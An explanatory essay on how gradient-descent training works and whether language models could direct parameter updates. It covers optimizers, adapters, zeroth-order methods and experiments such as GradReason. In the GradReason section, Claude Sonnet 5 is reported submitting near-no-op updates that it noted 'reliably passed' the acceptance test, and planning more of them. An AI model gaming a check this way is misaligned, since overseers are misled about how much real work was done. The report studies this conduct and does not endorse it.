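# Why gradient descent has stayed outside language-model control

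## How a training step works and where a language model could intervene

Almost all neural networks, including large language models, learn by gradient descent. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the search for values that make the calculation give good outputs. At each step, a program measures how badly the network does on some examples, works out which way each parameter should move to do a little better, and moves all of them slightly. It then repeats the process with new examples.

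Language models now do much of the work around this loop, such as choosing and writing training examples, grading outputs, and writing training code. But a fixed formula still computes almost every change to the parameters. People usually give four reasons for this, and experiments from October and November 2026 have cast doubt on some of them. Judging the reasons requires some understanding of how a single training step works.

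### One step, with numbers

A step begins with a batch, which is a random sample of the training data. For a language model, the data is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That takes at least about 350,000 steps. In the forward pass, the network processes the batch and gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in the text.

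The loss turns those predictions into a single number. For text, it is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A position contributes about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The ideal average would cover the whole training corpus, but Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that this would mean processing the entire corpus before every update. A random batch gives a noisy estimate that is right on average and takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

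Next comes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A procedure called backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass backwards through the network. The optimizer, or update rule, is the formula that turns the gradient into changes. In its barest form it is

$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} - \eta \times \text{gradient entry},$$

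where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The network now has new parameters, and the next batch comes in.

A network with two parameters is enough to show all of this. It multiplies its input $x$ by $a$, giving $h = ax$, and then multiplies $h$ by $b$, giving the prediction $p = bh$. If the input is 2, the correct answer is 5, and the parameters start at $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, then $h = 2$ and $p = 6$. The squared-error loss is $L = (6-5)^2 = 1$.

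Backpropagation starts from the end, where the loss changes with the prediction at the rate $2(p-5) = 2$. Since $p = bh$, the entry for $b$ is $\partial L/\partial b = 2 \times h = 4$. The loss changes with $h$ at the rate $2 \times b = 6$, and since $h = ax$, the entry for $a$ is $\partial L/\partial a = 6 \times 2 = 12$. Both entries use the rate $2(p-5)$, which the procedure computed only once. In a deep network, the same kind of reuse lets a single backward pass compute the entries for billions of parameters.

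With a learning rate of 0.01, $a$ goes from 1 to 0.88 and $b$ from 3 to 2.96. The prediction becomes 5.21 and the loss drops from 1 to about 0.044. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same gradient gives $a = -0.2$ and $b = 2.6$, a prediction of $-1.04$, and a loss of about 36. The gradient is reliable only near the current parameter values, so training takes many small steps.

The entry for $a$ also depends on $b$. If $b$ had started at 1, the prediction would have been 2, the entry for $a$ would have been $-12$, and $a$ would have needed to increase instead of decrease. Even in a network this small, the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of the others.

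### What AdamW and Muon add

Developers of large models use more elaborate rules than the bare one. The standard choice for nearly a decade has been Adam or its close variant AdamW. For every parameter, AdamW maintains one running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, writes it as follows, leaving out a correction that matters only early in training:

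$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameter, $g_t$ its gradient entry at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. DeepSeek sets $\beta_1$ to 0.9 and $\beta_2$ to 0.95, so the two averages mainly cover roughly the last ten and twenty steps. Averaging reduces the noise from individual batches. The division evens out the step sizes, so a parameter with consistently large gradients does not get consistently large changes. In the two-parameter example, the first AdamW step (with the early correction, and ignoring decay) would move $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, although their gradient entries are 12 and 4.

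The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's peak learning rate, it shrinks weights by 0.002% per step. Engineers first used weight decay to stop networks from memorizing their data. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) argues that with today's quantities of data, its main benefits are stable training and a lower final loss.

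Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once, and most of a language model's parameters are in matrices. Any matrix of proposed changes can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength, and a few strong directions usually dominate. Muon keeps the directions but sets all the strengths to about 1. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the purpose is to have the network learn in the rarer directions too. In symbols, Muon replaces the running sum of gradients $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ with $UV^\top$. Computing $UV^\top$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with repeated matrix multiplications. DeepSeek uses ten rounds of these. Each of the last two rounds changes a strength $s$ to $2s - 1.5s^3 + 0.5s^5$, which turns 0.8 into 0.996 and leaves 1 unchanged. DeepSeek still uses AdamW for some parts of the network, including the token embeddings (the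 lists of numbers that represent input tokens) and the output layer.

Developers of leading open models usually disclose whether they use these rules, but developers of the strongest closed models rarely do. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026) looked up the optimizers of some prominent models and of the 28 that scored highest in May 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several benchmarks. Every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. DeepSeek-V3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super used AdamW, while GLM-5 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 used forms of Muon. Kimi K2's developers report in *Kimi K2* (2025) that they added a fix for instability and then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. The researchers found no disclosure for GPT-5, Gemini, Claude or Grok.

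Developers of open models are moving towards Muon. Apte writes that the open frontier mixture-of-experts models (models in which only part of the network runs for each token) released since 2025 with published recipes have adopted it. That looks slightly too strong, since Nemotron 3 Super is an open mixture-of-experts model from 2026 and its developers used AdamW. Developers are also still refining Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports better results from applying it separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units with which a model relates tokens to each other.

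The gain from any of this is less clear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW with about half the training computation. Xu concludes that no optimizer offers such a saving everywhere. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 optimizers by training about 2,900 models and found that the ranking changed with model size, batch size and length of training. On a small model, for example, a version of Muon beat AdamW in short runs, but its lead shrank in longer ones.

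Each of these rules is a few lines of arithmetic that turn gradients into parameter changes, with no step at which anyone considers what the network is learning. For the question of control, this shared feature matters more than which rule is best.

### Six places to act

A language model could act on training in six places: the data, the loss or reward, the update rule, the parts of a gradient that the optimizer applies, the weights, and evaluation.

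A language model has indirect control when it changes the data, the loss or reward, or the update rule, because the arithmetic they go into still determines how each parameter changes. It has direct control when it chooses the values to add to the parameters, or which parts of a gradient to apply. Evaluation alone changes no parameters, so it is neither kind of control.

Suppose a company is training a chat model by reinforcement learning. The optimizer still works from a gradient, and training tries to raise a score called the reward, which here comes from users clicking a thumbs-up. Users like praise, so after some thousands of steps the chat model is calling hopeless business plans brilliant. The company assigns a second language model to fix this.

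The second model could intervene on the data by reading conversations before they enter a batch. It could remove those in which empty praise earned a thumbs-up and write new ones in which the assistant points out flaws in the plan. The gradient would then update the parameters differently, without the second model needing to know which ones changed.

It could also leave the conversations unchanged and adjust the score, deducting points whenever an answer praises a plan that doesn't deserve it. Labs already use language models as graders in this way. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, DeepSeek dropped the usual separate reward model, which outputs only a score, and has the model being trained grade answers against written criteria. To reduce flattery, one would want the grader to be a different model from the one being trained.

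The update rule offers less precise control, because nothing in the formula for AdamW refers to flattery or any other behaviour. The second model could lower the learning rate when the chat model flatters too much, or rewrite the formula while training runs, as language-model agents did in the recent experiments. But a lower learning rate slows down everything the chat model is learning, including good habits. A rule that singled out particular weights because of what they do would be more precise, but it would no longer be indirect control, since the second model would be choosing which parts of the gradient to apply.

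That choice is the fourth place to act. After backpropagation produces the gradient and before the optimizer uses it, the second model decides which parts to let through. It might block the entries for certain layers, or remove the component that makes flattery more likely and let the rest pass. Because a batch gradient is the average of the gradients from individual examples, discarding one example's whole gradient amounts to leaving that example out of the batch, which is data selection. Filtering does something new when it removes part of an example's gradient, keeping what the model being trained would learn about business plans from a conversation while dropping what it would learn about praise.

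Editing the weights directly doesn't require a gradient. The second model would open the file of weights, find the numbers the flattery depends on, and replace them. This is easy in the two-parameter network, where setting $b$ to 2.5 and leaving $a$ at 1 makes the prediction exactly 5. Doing the same to a chat model requires knowing what its numbers do. The late-2026 experiments in which language models edited weights used small networks.

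Finally, the second model could evaluate the chat model, for example by showing it 200 bad business plans every thousand steps and counting how many it praises. The count affects training only if someone acts on it, such as by going back to an earlier copy of the weights or changing the data or the reward. DeepSeek's training system does a simple version of this automatically, without a language model. When a detector finds a jump in the loss, the system returns to a slightly earlier state and trains in a more stable mode for a while.

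### The four premises

The usual case for leaving parameter changes to arithmetic rests on four premises.

1. Each update changes far too many values for a language model to decide them.
2. A language model's decisions take too long and cost too much to fit inside a training step.
3. No language model can read a network's weights well enough to know what a given change would do.
4. Simple loss signals already train networks so well that finer control would add little.

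The number of values, the delay and cost, and the unreadable weights are practical obstacles that would stand in the way of direct control by a language model even if a lab badly wanted it. If those obstacles disappeared, the success of simple loss signals would still give labs a reason not to bother with direct control.

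## The number of values in each update

An update has one value per parameter, and the largest models have a trillion parameters or more. A language model writes its output one token at a time, so it can't write out a single update, let alone the hundreds of thousands in a training run.

To estimate the time and cost, we can assume that each value takes 4 tokens, enough for a sign and a few digits, and that the model writes 100 tokens a second at $20 per million tokens.

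| Values in the update | Tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4 trillion | about 1,270 years | $80 million |
| 0.8 billion | 3.2 billion | about a year | $64,000 |
| 131,072 | 524,288 | about 87 minutes | about $10 |

The top row is the size of a very large model, and the middle row is the size of a small one. The bottom row is the number of weights in one of the late-2026 editing experiments.

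Even under better assumptions, the update in the top row would be slow and expensive. If a thousand copies of the language model each wrote a share of the values, the update would still take about 15 months and cost 80 million dollars. A run of 350,000 such updates, roughly the minimum for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would cost 28 trillion dollars. Anyone could afford at least a single update of the size in the bottom row.

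### How backpropagation fills in a trillion values

Gradient descent also has to produce a trillion values per step, so the number of values can't be the whole obstacle. Gradient descent and a language model differ in how much computation they need to produce each value.

A slow way to compute a gradient is to nudge each parameter in turn, run the network again and see how the loss changes. In the two-parameter network, raising $a$ from 1 to 1.001 raises the loss from 1 to about 1.012, so the gradient's entry for $a$ is about 12. This method takes an extra forward pass for every parameter, or a trillion extra passes for a trillion-parameter model.

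Backpropagation avoids the extra passes by reusing calculations, as in the two-parameter example. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) puts the computation for all the gradients at about that of a single forward pass, since one error signal per neuron (a unit that produces one of a layer's outputs) is used for all the weights leading into that neuron. More exactly, the forward pass does one matrix multiplication per weight matrix and the backward pass does two. One carries the error signals back a layer, and the other uses them to compute the gradient entries for the weights. A complete step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however many parameters there are.

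In a model that uses all its parameters for every token, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. If a trillion-parameter model of this kind wrote the update for another, using four tokens per value, each value would take about 8 trillion operations. A forward and backward pass over DeepSeek's largest batch, 94.4 million tokens, would take about 570 million operations per value. Writing the update would therefore take about 14,000 times as much computation, with no guarantee that the values would be any good.

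### Searching with scores alone

A language model that proposes parameter values and then learns only how well they did has much less to go on than an optimizer with a gradient. Researchers call methods with this limitation zeroth-order. The best known are evolution strategies, which add random noise to the parameters, score the result, and repeat this for a population of $N$ noisy copies. In the version that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes, each step adds an average of the noise, weighted by score:

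$$\text{new values} = \text{old values} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\left(s_1 z_1 + s_2 z_2 + \dots + s_N z_N\right).$$

Here $z_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $s_n$ is that copy's score after normalization, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Each update moves the parameters towards the noise in high-scoring copies and away from the noise in low-scoring ones.

Each trial returns one number, whereas the gradient has $d$ entries, one per parameter. If the score is roughly linear over the range of the noise, the cosine of the angle between the estimate from $N$ trials and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{N/(N+d)}$. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. With a billion parameters and a thousand trials, the cosine is about 0.001, so nearly all of the step is noise. *Zeroth order optimization for pretraining language models* (Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues, 2025) identified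 this curse of dimensionality as the main obstacle to using such methods for pretraining, which is training a language model from scratch.

A language model might do better than random noise because it can reason about the problem. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) describes OPRO, a method from a few years earlier in which a language model proposes solutions, a separate program scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt for the next round. Its developers tried it on linear regression, on finding short routes through a set of cities, and on the wording of prompts. Another method, LMEA, had the model combine and mutate good solutions, and was competitive on route-finding and similar problems.

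Guo and Bereyhi tested how OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview perform as the list of numbers gets longer. They used problems that ordinary solvers can handle, with 30 random instances at each size. In the easiest problem, the model divides a fixed power budget among $K$ radio channels so that they carry as much data as possible, and replies with a list of exactly $K$ numbers. On the first attempt, o4-mini gave a valid answer about half the time at 90 channels. Gemini gave a valid answer more than half the time up to about 170 channels and more than a third of the time up to 400, but it never found the optimum with 190 or more channels.

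Feedback helped a lot. When the models had up to five attempts and an outside program identified their errors, Gemini gave valid answers in more than 90% of cases at 200 channels. A less familiar problem, finding the point closest to a given one under several constraints, was much harder. Even with five attempts, Gemini's share of valid answers fell from 93.3% for 30 numbers to 13.3% for 60.

Some of the invalid answers were nearly right. In one case, o4-mini's allocation followed the correct pattern but added up to 60.4482 when the budget was 60. With longer lists, the most common failure was giving the wrong number of values. This mistake would ruin a written update, because one missing value would shift all the later ones onto the wrong parameters.

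Neither model is strong by the standards of December 2026, and newer ones can probably manage longer lists. But the longest list in the study had 800 numbers, about a billionth of what a trillion-parameter update needs. Gemini's reasoning is perhaps more informative than its scores. It worked out the textbook method for the radio problem, which raises the channels to a common level, without naming it, but then made mistakes in the long list of arithmetic. A conventional solver does that arithmetic in milliseconds, so a model in this position would do better to write a program.

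### Short programs that set many values

An instruction such as "multiply every weight in layer 12 by 0.98" takes about a dozen tokens and can change billions of values. So an update can have a short description no matter how many values it changes.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights*, the engineer Divyansh Agrawal added 11 layers in front of the language model Qwen 3.5 4B, and these layers work as a simple computer processor. A compiler computed every weight in them, with no training. The processor ran 18 million instructions without an error. The additions roughly doubled the model's size, to almost 19 gigabytes.

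This was possible because a processor has an exact specification, which a compiler can translate into numbers. Nobody has such an exact specification, in terms of weights, for a change in behavior like praising bad business plans less.

Most possible updates have no short description. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ different programs of 1,000 tokens, but a trillion 16-bit values can take about $10^{4.8\text{ trillion}}$ different settings, so programs of that length could produce almost none of them. A program can get around this limit by taking data as input. AdamW is only a few lines long, yet it can produce a huge variety of updates because the gradient supplies the detail. Whoever writes such a program, including an agent that rewrites optimizer code, therefore has only indirect control over the update. Short programs can give direct control only if the updates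 worth making are among the few that have short descriptions.

### Fine-tuning with a handful of numbers

Parameter counts overstate how many real choices a network offers. The two-parameter network predicts $p = abx$, so its predictions depend only on the product $ab$. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 2.5$ gives the same predictions as $a = 5$ and $b = 0.5$. Larger networks have similar redundancies. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*).

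Much larger savings are possible in fine-tuning, where developers adapt a model that has already gone through pretraining. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, LoRA trains $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ values instead of $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and $r = 1$, that is 8,192 values instead of 16.8 million.

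A variant called LoRA-XS splits $W$ into directions and strengths, as Muon does with its matrix of gradients. It keeps $r$ of the directions fixed and trains only an $r$-by-$r$ matrix $R$ that mixes them. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which cuts the number further by building each $R$ out of fixed random matrices:

$$R_m = \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i^{(m)}.$$

Here $m$ labels the weight matrix, the $P_i^{(m)}$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the $u$ numbers in $v$. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven matrices in each, so one number per matrix would make 560 in total. If all the matrices share the same $v$, a single number is enough to define a change to the whole model.

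*How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts the trainable values for LoRA and LoRA-XS on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. Under the earlier assumptions, a language model could write out these values as follows.

| Adapter | Values | Time to write | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, $r = 32$ | 81 million | about 5 weeks | $6,480 |
| LoRA, $r = 1$ | 2.5 million | about 28 hours | $200 |
| LoRA-XS, $r = 32$ | about 200,000 | just over 2 hours | $16 |
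| LoRA-XS, $r = 1$ | 196 | 8 seconds | 2 cents |
| TinyLoRA, $u = 13$ | 13 | half a second | a tenth of a cent |

The update at the bottom of this table has only 13 numbers, few enough for a language model to write out, but the model would still have to know which numbers to write. They multiply random matrices, so none of them stands for anything a person or a language model could name, such as flattery or arithmetic. Developers normally find them with gradients, for example with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question against each other. *How Low Can You Go* instead uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on $v$ and uses it to choose the next $v$ to try. A language model could make that choice instead, and with so few numbers it would run into little of the trouble that Guo and Bereyhi found, but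 it would have only the scores of earlier attempts to guide it.

The savings are also limited to fine-tuning. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 26 bytes, which may be enough to change how a model uses what it has already learned, but can't store what a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. To replace the gradient in pretraining, a language model would have to supply far more information.

### Networks that output weights

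The token-by-token limit comes from how language models write, and other neural networks don't have it. Even a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at once, often more than 100,000 numbers, before it picks one token and discards the rest. A network that outputs weights can produce a great many of them in parallel.

Such networks are called hypernetworks, and Han and colleagues group them with other models that generate weights, such as diffusion models like those used for images. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* argues that generating weights works because good models occupy small, highly structured regions of the space of possible weights. It reports that generated weights often match fine-tuning while requiring far fewer resources for adaptation, and lists adapters and mid-sized models among the practical uses.

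*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to a language model directing another network's weights. A user describes a task in ordinary language, such as repairing malformed data files or picking out the important lines in a log. A 4-billion-parameter "compiler", trained on 10 million examples, produces an adapter for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose own weights stay fixed. With these adapters, the small model matched a directly prompted 32-billion-parameter model while using about a fiftieth of the memory.

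Here a model directly sets the values that go into another network without using a gradient, and the large number of values does not prevent this. But the compiler learned to do this through ordinary training on a very large set of examples made for the purpose. It also produces a single adapter for a single described task. Steering a training run would mean choosing thousands of successive changes to a network that keeps changing, and examples of that would be much harder to collect.

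### Training without backpropagation

At least in fine-tuning, score-only search has worked much better on large networks than the cosine formula suggests. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of models with billions of them, without first reducing the number of dimensions. This probably worked for the same reason the tiny adapters did: many different changes to a pretrained model can improve it, so the search doesn't have to match the gradient closely.

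In July 2026, Gan and Isola reported in *Iterative RandOpt* that four rounds of random weight search brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 92.87% on a set of school mathematics problems. Evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* that models trained with evolution strategies can also lose abilities they had before.

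Pretraining is harder because there is no capable model to start from. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining requires large populations. The paper introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes these practical by giving the noise a low-rank form like LoRA's, which speeds up training a hundredfold on billion-parameter models. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) instead divides the language model into experts that train independently.

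The biggest advance came in October 2026 with *Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), from Q Labs, a small laboratory. The method adds the noise to each layer's outputs instead of the weights, separately for every token, so one forward pass tests thousands of variations. Noise gets a higher reward if it lowers the loss on its own token or later ones, and the reward-weighted average of the noise estimates the error signal at that layer's outputs. Multiplying this signal by the layer's inputs gives a value for every weight.

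Dust uses the same structure that makes backpropagation efficient. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 1,000 error signals per token, so a random search over the error signals instead of the weights has a thousandth as many unknowns. The researchers extrapolate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL. They also found that, at most population sizes, a 243-million-parameter model did better than one 120 times smaller, although search is usually expected to get worse as networks grow.

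How Dust compares with backpropagation depends on the optimizer and the number of passes over the data. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) describes an outside replication by SOTAAZ Lab in *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了*. Dust roughly matched the plainest form of gradient descent, but backpropagation did clearly better, with much less computation, when it used a better optimizer or made several passes over the data. Dust's largest pretraining runs used 20 million tokens, and some of its reported wins came from fitted curves, not completed runs.

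Q Labs then set up a public contest on a 37.7-million-parameter model with 10 million training tokens. *Noise* (2026) reports that contestants cut the time to reach a set loss from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds within ten days. They also got a lower final loss than backpropagation with Adam, 3.676 against 3.769, though backpropagation with the contestants' own optimizer reached an even lower loss. Q Labs cautions that most of the records are tuned to this one setting.

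None of these methods gives a language model control over training. The noise is random, and a formula turns the scores into an update, as AdamW does with gradients. The methods show that a network can learn without a backward pass, but they don't address who or what directs its learning. A language model could decide what earns a high score, but it can already do that when training uses backpropagation.

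Evolution strategies also allow compact updates. A random-number generator can recreate the noise added to each copy of the model from a single starting number, called a seed. Thirty seeds and thirty scores, about 240 tokens in total, therefore specify a change to every weight in a billion-parameter model. A language model could write those tokens in under three seconds, but it would have to test each seed to find out whether it was good.

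So the premise holds for a language model that writes an update value by value, at least for any network large enough to be useful. It doesn't hold for compact changes, such as a short program, a few coefficients or an adapter produced in parallel. For those, the difficulty is choosing a change that will have the intended effect, and doing so soon enough and with little enough computation to be worthwhile.

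## The time and money each decision costs

The second premise is that a language model decides too slowly, and at too high a price, to take part in training steps. How slow is too slow depends on the length of a step and on how often the model has to decide. If a consultation takes $L$ seconds, a step takes $s$ seconds, and training stops to consult the model every $k$ steps, then waiting lengthens the run by the fraction

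$$\text{overhead} = \frac{L}{k \cdot s}.$$

If each training step takes one second, pausing for 30 seconds every 100 steps to consult a language model makes the run 30% longer. If each step takes a hundredth of a second, the same schedule makes the run 31 times as long.

The model's decisions can make up for some of this time if they let training finish in fewer steps. An experiment from November 2026 measured both the delay and the time saved.

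### GradReason

*GradReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) uses a language model to try to shorten the training of small image classifiers. The ordinary recipe makes 80 passes, or epochs, over the training images. The paper tests whether a model that reads the history of a run can replace some of these epochs with a calculation that takes less compute.

After ten ordinary epochs, training pauses every ten epochs for a new conversation with the language model. The model gets copies of the weights from the last ten epochs, the average gradient of each recent epoch, the optimizer's running averages, and the accuracy and loss so far. It can analyse all this by running Python in a restricted environment and can score up to eight sets of weights on held-out images.

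The model then submits a short program that computes new weights from the history, along with a plan for the next ten epochs, such as DVDVDVDVDV. Each D is an ordinary pass over the data, and each V is a "virtual" epoch that runs the program instead. The model can also end the run early, and it writes notes for its next consultation because no memory carries over between conversations.

The program can do arithmetic on recorded weights and gradients, but it can't compute a new gradient because it has no access to the training images. The model's control is still indirect, since it chooses a calculation and the detail comes from the recorded numbers.

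Every virtual epoch has to pass a test on 5,000 held-out images. If $A$ is the accuracy on these images and $\ell$ the loss, training keeps the new weights $\tilde{w}$ only if

$$A(\tilde{w}) \ge A(w_{\text{ref}}) - 0.3 \text{ points} \quad\text{and}\quad \ell(\tilde{w}) \le 1.01\,\ell(w_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $w_{\text{ref}}$ is the last set of weights that training kept. After a failure, training goes back to $w_{\text{ref}}$ and runs only ordinary epochs until the next consultation.

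The researchers made 120 runs with three networks (ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes. Claude Opus 5.5 directed 12 runs, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 directed another 12, and two fixed rules that use no language model directed 12 each.

The remaining 72 runs used the ordinary recipe at six lengths from 10 to 80 epochs, with a learning rate that fell to zero by the end of each run. These runs are the fairest comparison, because anyone can save epochs by planning a shorter run.

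Both fixed rules kept the acceptance test and tried two virtual epochs in every ten. One could only extrapolate, which means moving the weights further in the direction of the last epoch, as some earlier methods for skipping training do. The other could also average recent copies of the weights, and the researchers wrote it after both language models had used averaging in a pilot.

| Director | Ordinary epochs used | Epochs saved | GPU time saved | Accuracy against the 80-epoch recipe | Accuracy against the recipe with equal data |
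|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 53.8 | 32.8% | 22.5% | −0.31 points | +0.18 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 63.8 | 20.3% | 12.1% | −0.17 points | +0.15 points |
| Rule with averaging | 60.0 | 25.0% | 19.6% | −0.19 points | +0.29 points |
| Rule without averaging | 75.7 | 5.4% | 0.9% | +0.02 points | +0.13 points |

Opus used about a third fewer epochs and lost little accuracy. But with 12 runs per method, none of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Planning a shorter run from the start would have given about the same accuracy without a language model.

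### What the language models contributed

Opus usually settled on its method at the first consultation. In one ResNet-18 run, it found that the average gradients of consecutive epochs were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.03, which suggested that much of the movement in the weights was noise. It then tested several sets of weights on the held-out images. The current weights scored 84.28%, an extrapolation scored 48.22%, and the average of the last five copies of the weights scored 88.66%.

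Opus went on to use averaging in all 12 runs. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so accuracy jumped each time, but early in training the gain disappeared after the next ordinary epoch. The averages had replaced training epochs while the learning rate kept falling on schedule, and they hadn't improved the course of the network's training.

Comparing Opus with the two fixed rules helps separate the model's contribution from the surrounding system's. The rule without averaging failed the acceptance test in 70 of 92 attempts. The rule with averaging saved 25.0% of the epochs, and 12 runs are too few to distinguish that from Opus's 32.8%. So Opus's contribution was to pick a suitable technique during a single run. Once someone knows the technique, a few fixed lines of code can apply it without consulting the model.

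Averaging was also well known before either model was trained. The pilot instructions may have suggested it too, but the researchers removed all such guidance before the main runs.

Sonnet's savings are less impressive than they look, because 87% of its accepted virtual epochs moved the weights less than 5% as far as an ordinary epoch would have. The test for accepting an update only checks whether the network got worse, so an update that changes almost nothing is bound to pass. In its notes, Sonnet called one of these steps "a near-no-op" that reliably passed the test, and planned four more like it.

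Opus's updates were much larger, typically moving the weights 73% as far as an ordinary epoch does, but its ResNet-18 runs still finished 0.94 points below the full recipe. Every virtual epoch accepted in those runs had passed the same test, which compares the new weights with the ones they replace and so can't show whether an ordinary epoch would have improved the model more.

Training paused during each Opus consultation, which took 29 seconds on average. These pauses added about 3.0 minutes per run, while Opus's changes saved 1.4 minutes of computing. The full recipe took 6.1 minutes on average. The percentage increase in training time, calculated for each run and then averaged, was 39%, and the largest increase was on the fastest network. Sonnet's consultations took 86 seconds and made runs 174% longer.

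The fees came to $0.68 per run for Opus and $0.89 for Sonnet, which costs less per token but wrote three times as many tokens.

### From milliseconds to 20 seconds per step

The delay was long relative to training because the steps were so short. An epoch of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 2.4 seconds and covered 45,000 images in batches of 128. That makes 352 steps of about 7 milliseconds each, so a 29-second consultation lasted as long as about 4,250 steps. Each consultation covered the next ten epochs, or 3,520 steps. Opus took longer to plan those epochs than the 24 seconds the ordinary recipe would have taken to run them, and the formula gives an overhead of $29/24$, or 121%.

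Large language models have much longer steps. A complete step takes about six operations per parameter per token. For a model with $N$ active parameters (those it uses for each token), a batch of $B$ tokens, and $G$ GPUs that each perform $v$ operations per second, the step time is therefore roughly

$$s \approx \frac{6NB}{Gv}.$$

Published timings from one run provide a check. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes further training to adapt an NVIDIA model to Indian languages. On 128 H200 GPUs, with batches of 16.8 million tokens, each training step took 11.4 to 11.6 seconds, and each GPU performed about 257 trillion operations per second.

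*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports 3.2 billion active parameters for the model, excluding embeddings. With these numbers, the formula gives 9.8 seconds, which is about 15% too low. Part of the gap probably comes from the missing embeddings, and part from the work of relating tokens to each other, which the formula ignores.

The American company Arcee AI has disclosed enough about a much larger run to estimate its step time. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and trained on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 B300 GPUs. For most of the run, a batch held 16,384 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 134 million tokens. One step therefore took

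$$6 \times 13\text{ billion} \times 134\text{ million} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. If each GPU managed 255 trillion operations per second, about the same as in the Nemotron run, a step took 20 seconds.

The B300 is a newer chip than the H200, so this speed is only a guess, but the length of the run supports it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that pretraining took 33 days, which means Arcee processed about 6 million tokens per second. At that rate, a step took about 17 seconds with the smaller batches used at first and 22.5 seconds with the larger ones used later. The whole run took about 139,000 steps, averaging 20.5 seconds each. If the 33 days include stoppages for the hardware faults that Arcee reports, the steps were slightly shorter.

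| Run | Time per step | Steps during a 29-second consultation | Overhead with a consultation every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.007 s | about 4,250 | 425% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 128 GPUs | 11.5 s | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| Trinity Large, 2,048 GPUs | 20.5 s | 1.4 | 0.14% |

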